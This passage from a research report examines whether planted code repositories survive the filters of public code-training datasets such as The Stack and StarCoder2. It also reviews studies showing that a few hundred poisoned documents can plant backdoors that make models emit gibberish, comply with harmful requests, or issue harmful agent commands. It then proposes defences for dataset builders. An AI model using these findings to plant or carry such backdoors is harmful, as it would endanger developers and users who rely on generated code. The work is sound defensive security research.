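| Stars | not documented | not applied | tie-break | tie-break | not documented | not applied | hard |
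| Licence | not documented | hard | hard | hard | not documented | hard | not reached |
| Near-duplicates | not documented | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard | not reached |
| Line, letter and generated-code rules | hard | not applied | hard | hard | hard | not documented | not reached |
| Learned quality score | not documented | not applied | not applied | not applied | no cutoff documented | hard | not reached |
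| Malware scan | not documented | hard from v1.2 | hard | not documented | not documented | not documented | not reached |
| Volume limits | not documented | not applied | random loss, but not in Python | caps on other formats, random loss above 1.5 GB | not documented | not documented | not reached |
| Files left of twenty | about 20, if collected | 20 | about 20 | about 20 | about 20 | about 3 | 0 |

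The Codex column is the least certain because *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* does not explain how OpenAI chose the 54 million public repositories it collected code from. If `ledger-tools` was among them, its files would pass every rule OpenAI lists, because they have short lines, consist mostly of letters and do not look machine-generated.

A planted repository of twenty Python bookkeeping scripts would have needed only one logged event on GitHub to get onto BigCode's list for the first version of The Stack. Its MIT licence satisfies the licence rule, and near-duplicate removal would keep all twenty files because they resemble nothing else. StarCoder2 adds the file rules and an antivirus scan. The file rules removed only 1.3% of Python files, so a set of twenty would lose less than one on average. If each file passed or failed independently, all twenty would pass about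 77% of the time. The antivirus signatures are unlikely to match a bookkeeping script.

StarCoder2 and The Stack v3 both use stars to choose between copies, and `ledger-tools` has no copies. The volume limits don't affect it either. StarCoder2 kept almost all Python code. The Stack v3 sets fixed budgets for XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript, none of which the project contains. It also thins out repositories larger than 1.5 GB, but `ledger-tools` is far smaller.

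The training data for phi-1 came from the deduplicated first version of The Stack, so it had already passed those filters. A learned filter for educational value then kept about a sixth of the tokens. If the twenty files scored like average ones, three or four would remain. But one author's files tend to share a style, so the filter might well keep most of them or none. This is the only one of the seven pipelines in which the content of an ordinary file makes a large difference, and the graders looked for clear teaching examples, not safe ones.

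The Stack v3 training set includes small repositories with zero stars, forks, issues and pull requests. The first three published sample rows are all examples: a training exercise with 15 files, a practice navigation bar with one file and a survey about music with two.

### Forks, near-copies and compromised projects

`ledger-tools` is original and new. Other kinds of planted repository would meet different filters:

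| Kind of repository | The Stack v3 | Pipeline that removes only identical files | Star-gated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and original, no stars | kept | kept | excluded |
| Fork without stars | not downloaded | changed and added files kept | excluded |
| Near-copy of a popular project, not recorded as a fork | altered files usually lose to the originals, added files kept | changed and added files kept | excluded |
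| Popular project that an intruder has altered | kept | kept | kept |

The table assumes a permissive licence and files that pass the rules about form.

If someone forks a library of 2,000 files and adds twenty of their own, near-duplicate removal would collapse the copied files but treat the twenty additions as new code. The Stack v3 can exclude the additions before that step, because its crawler does not download forks with fewer than five stars. BigCode documented no such rule for the first version of The Stack.

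The pipeline for the first DeepSeek-Coder model would probably have excluded this fork in another way. It compared whole repositories, and the fork shares 2,000 of its 2,020 files with the original. If the files are of similar length, the two repositories would be about 0.99 similar, so the pipeline should keep only one of them. Removing duplicates by repository scored worse than removing them by file in the OpenCoder experiment, but it is better at excluding forks with a few added files.

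A near-copy is an altered copy of a project that someone uploads as a new repository instead of forking it on GitHub. The fork rule can't detect it, but the tie-break usually removes its altered files, as with the copy of `client.py` in `weekend-app`. A pipeline that removes only identical files keeps both versions if a single word differs. OpenAI describes the Codex files as "unique", which may mean only that it removed identical files.

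Altering an already popular project is harder, because an intruder needs access to it or must get a change past its maintainers. Once the change is in, the project's popularity helps it pass filters based on stars, and its long history would satisfy most age or activity checks.

Time is the main limit on this kind of tampering, because a change never enters the dataset if maintainers undo it before the crawler visits. The remaining filters are rules about form, a malware scan if there is one, and any check of what the code does.

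### Where popularity matters

Schuster and colleagues expected developers to choose training repositories by their stars, and several later threat models make the same assumption. This is true of datasets that require a minimum number of stars, such as the Pile, the PolyCoder training set and the crawl of *daVinci-LLM*. But stars can be bought, so the threshold does not exclude an attacker who is willing to pay.

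None of the three versions of The Stack has a star threshold for original code, so a planted repository of original code would not need stars to be included. Pipelines that filter by stars can also include data they don't filter this way. The *daVinci-LLM* team did not apply its star rule to Nvidia's datasets, so a project without stars could have entered through them if Nvidia had collected it.

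Popularity still matters for some kinds of data in larger pipelines, such as ByteDance's commits and Nvidia's pull requests, and perhaps for small fine-tuning sets. An auditor should therefore ask which part of the data a star rule covered and what the developers added from elsewhere.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Twenty files that get into a dataset may not change the model. Until recently, researchers usually expressed the amount of poison as a share of the corpus, often 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed share, it becomes impractical as datasets grow, because 0.1% of The Stack v3 training set would be almost five billion tokens.

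*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents in the training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran every combination with three random seeds, which produced 72 models.

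The planted backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, and 0.0035% for the smallest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect it.

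The team found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, it resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, it fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

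These results have limits that matter for code. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it before any later training. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive a commercial model's safety training, or establish whether more complex behaviours need more documents. The largest training run covered 260 billion tokens, about a nineteenth of The Stack v3 training set.

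Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these gaps with a harder behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on web text containing poison, then turned them into command-line agents through clean training that included instruction examples, safety preferences and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued a harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same request. One trigger was a rare string, and the other was an ordinary string that can occur in a user's request.

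| Poisoned documents | Runs | Success after all training |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | five, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, both triggers | 0% in all five |
| 2,500 | four, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, both triggers | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | three, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, rare string | 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% |
| about 500,000 (0.1% of tokens) | three seeds at 4 billion parameters, rare string | 10.5% on average |
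| about 500,000 (0.1% of tokens) | three seeds at 4 billion parameters, ordinary string | 92.7% on average |

The 500,000 figure is calculated from the published rates. Each run with fewer documents used a single seed, so differences of a few points between those runs mean little.

The 250-document runs of Hu and colleagues are not directly comparable with the experiments of Souly and colleagues, whose results they appear to contradict. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and Hu and colleagues' roughly 200, so 250 documents held about 420,000 poisoned tokens in the first study and 50,000 in the second. Hu and colleagues also measured a more complex behaviour, after all the training that followed pretraining. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 is best read as evidence about one kind of backdoor, measured at the end of pretraining, rather than as a general threshold.

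Both studies mixed poison into ordinary text, and neither reports how many documents it would take to produce insecure code suggestions. Hu and colleagues leave open a related case, in which a coding agent adds subtle vulnerabilities suited to each project. One attack by Schuster and colleagues raised the probability that a model's top suggestion was ECB from 0% to 100%, but they did this by tampering with the trained model, not by planting files.

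### Why the number of surviving files matters

If an attack's success depends on the number of planted files, a filter helps only as far as it reduces that number. Suppose an attacker has planted 1,000 files across a dataset and needs about 250 of them for the attack to work. A scanner that detects 60% of harmful files leaves 400, which is still enough. One that detects 90% leaves 100, the number at which Souly and colleagues' attacks failed. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall", and the scanners tested on agent skills are far from that.

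On this reasoning, the twenty files of `ledger-tools` would be too few even if they all survived filtering. They might also count as fewer than twenty examples, because The Stack v3 groups files by repository and a developer may join all of the project's files into one long training document. In the Pythia experiment, attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps. Repository grouping might therefore weaken a planted project slightly, but nobody has tested this for code.

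Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show how to estimate the survival rate for web text. They studied comments that strangers leave under web pages, and simulated every step so as not to post anything on real sites. Their estimate multiplies the chances at each stage:

`3.4% of pages accept comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% pass the data filters = 0.13%`

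The last factor combines three filters. A set of fixed rules passed 28.8% of the pages, a language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality score passed 47.1% of what remained. Removing duplicates made no difference. Pages with their natural comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so the filters treated planted and ordinary comments much alike.

StarCoder2's file rules kept almost 99 in 100 Python files, while web filters dropped more than nine in ten of the pages that Graf and colleagues followed. The comparison is rough, because the web filters also exclude other languages and judge whole pages by their topic. Even so, high removal rates for web pages are not good evidence of similar rates for source code. A builder could estimate how much a code pipeline keeps by adding harmless marked files to a private copy of the raw data and counting how many remain at the end.

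### Dilution, later training and other objections

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 20 times more clean text did not weaken the backdoor. This is the strongest reply to the common objection that a few files disappear among trillions of tokens. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports an even less intuitive result for fine-tuning. With 600 poisoned examples and up to 1,000 clean ones, two models showed a planted persona at most 8.3% of the time when the name Michael was present. With 20,000 clean examples, the rate rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it.

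Those runs also took more training steps, which could have caused the increase. In a control with the same number of steps and examples but only 100 poisoned ones, Gemma's rate was 7.7%, so the number of poisoned examples still mattered a great deal. The result applies to fine-tuning sets of about 20,000 examples, and extending it to a pretraining corpus would be a guess.

The objection is not fully answered. In the study by Hu and colleagues, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Dilution could explain the drop, but so could chance, because three seeds of the larger model gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1%.

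The evidence is divided on whether later training removes what a model picked up in pretraining. Hu and colleagues found that the ordinary-string backdoor survived every later stage, with rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three steps. Larger models were also more vulnerable. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer would not notice the problem from benchmark scores.

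Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They taught models to prefer one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and a model with 709 million kept less than 15%. A general preference for one option may fade more easily than a fixed response to a trigger. A tendency to choose ECB is more like the brand preference than the harmful command, so there is some reason to expect it to fade too. Continued clean training also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

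A random volume cap reduces the number of poisoned files but not their share of the data, so it helps if the attack's success depends on the number. If StarCoder2's cap on Java was random, it would have cut 500 planted files to about 210. Python had no such reduction. The protection is a side effect and disappears when developers raise the cap.

Rewriting the data may help against some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues tested synthetic rewriting, in which a language model paraphrases the corpus. It removed the signal from unnatural strings, such as those meant to produce gibberish, but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Insecure code that looks normal is more like a planted claim than a strange string, so a rewriting step like the one in SwallowCode offers limited reassurance.

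Commercial developers may run filters they don't disclose, so the open pipelines don't prove whether a particular commercial model is exposed or protected. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does than to guarantee clean data. They recommend isolated environments, limited permissions and human approval for risky commands.

### Documented cases

The evidence described here comes from experiments. Schuster and colleagues poisoned their own models, as did Hu and colleagues. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments. Souly and colleagues state that they demonstrate no attack that persists through realistic later training. None of these studies searched for or documented planted public code that changed the behaviour of a model already in use.

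They report no case, but that is weak evidence that none has occurred. To prove one, an investigator would have to find the planted files, show that they were in the training data, and show that they changed the model's behavior. The second step is possible for The Stack and models trained on it, but not for most commercial models. The third would normally require training a comparison model without the files. An insecure suggestion alone doesn't prove poisoning, because programmers were using ECB before anyone studied poisoning, and a model can learn it from their honest mistakes.

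### Changes that would raise an attacker's cost

Some existing filters improve security, and a few more checks would be easy to add. The table compares their effects with the published data losses, which are only roughly comparable because they come from different datasets.

| Change | Planted repositories it hinders | Cost in data |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate removal with a popularity tie-break | near-copies and tampered copies of popular files | 13% of volume in The Stack v3, 54% in v1 |
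| Second check of each repository before release | projects that disappear soon after the crawl | no published figure |
| Dropping files that a later bug fix replaced | compromised projects, once repaired | about 1.5% to 3% of files |
| Rules against known insecure calls | any file that contains such a call | the share of files that the rules flag |
| Limit on files from each new owner | accounts that publish many files | no published figure |
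| Five-star threshold for all repositories | new projects, forks and near-copies without stars | 69% of volume in SantaCoder's base set |
| Requiring a recognised permissive licence | almost none | 78% of Python files in The Stack v1 |

Near-duplicate removal is the easiest to justify, since it also improves benchmark scores. Any pipeline that removes only identical files should add it.

Of the checks that no pipeline here documents, revisiting the repositories after the crawl offers the most benefit for the effort. The crawl for The Stack v3 ended in August 2025, and the dataset came out in July 2026. Its builders could have revisited the repository pages during those eleven months without making the data any less fresh. This would have removed projects that GitHub had taken down for abuse. It would also have removed honest projects whose owners had deleted them, which many of those owners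 would welcome. BigCode failed to clone 38% of the names on its first list, but those names had accumulated over seven years, so the loss within one year should be much smaller.

A second visit could also detect tampering in established projects, which no star rule can do. If maintainers have repaired a file since the crawl, the builder can drop the earlier version. This would remove an estimated 1.5% to 3% of files, based on the study of The Stack v2 by Jahanshahi and Mockus. The estimate multiplies the share of files with a newer version by the share of those that a bug fix had replaced. Their sample has known problems, so the real share could differ. Most of the dropped files would contain ordinary bugs, so losing them would do a model little harm.

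Security rules are the only item in the table that would directly catch the ECB calls in `ledger-tools`. They don't depend on star counts or account history, and they apply equally to new projects and compromised ones. They miss any insecure practice that no rule describes.

A limit per owner follows from the finding that the number of documents matters. For example, a builder could take at most 100 files from any owner whose repositories are all less than a year old. Small new projects would keep all their files, but large ones would lose some. The metadata that Hugging Face publishes with the full corpus includes the owner's name, the creation date and the number of files, so anyone could calculate how many files the rule would remove before adopting it. The benefit is modest because fake-star campaigns have used hundreds of thousands of accounts, so an attacker can probably obtain several.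 However, a group of new accounts with similar projects is easier to notice than one.

The star threshold would exclude all of `ledger-tools`, but it discards more data than any other useful change in the table, and it lowered benchmark scores in the SantaCoder experiment. For partial protection, a builder could apply it only to files with security-sensitive calls, such as those that encrypt data or check certificates. Most of the corpus would be unaffected, but the remaining security code would come from fewer projects, and nobody has measured how that affects a model.

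A stricter licence rule removes a lot of code and gives almost no protection, since anyone can add a licence file. *The Stack* lists 106.9 million Python files under all licences and 23.6 million in the permissive set. Part of the difference is copyleft projects, which the later versions also exclude. A stricter rule would also exclude code from honest students and hobbyists who never thought about licensing.
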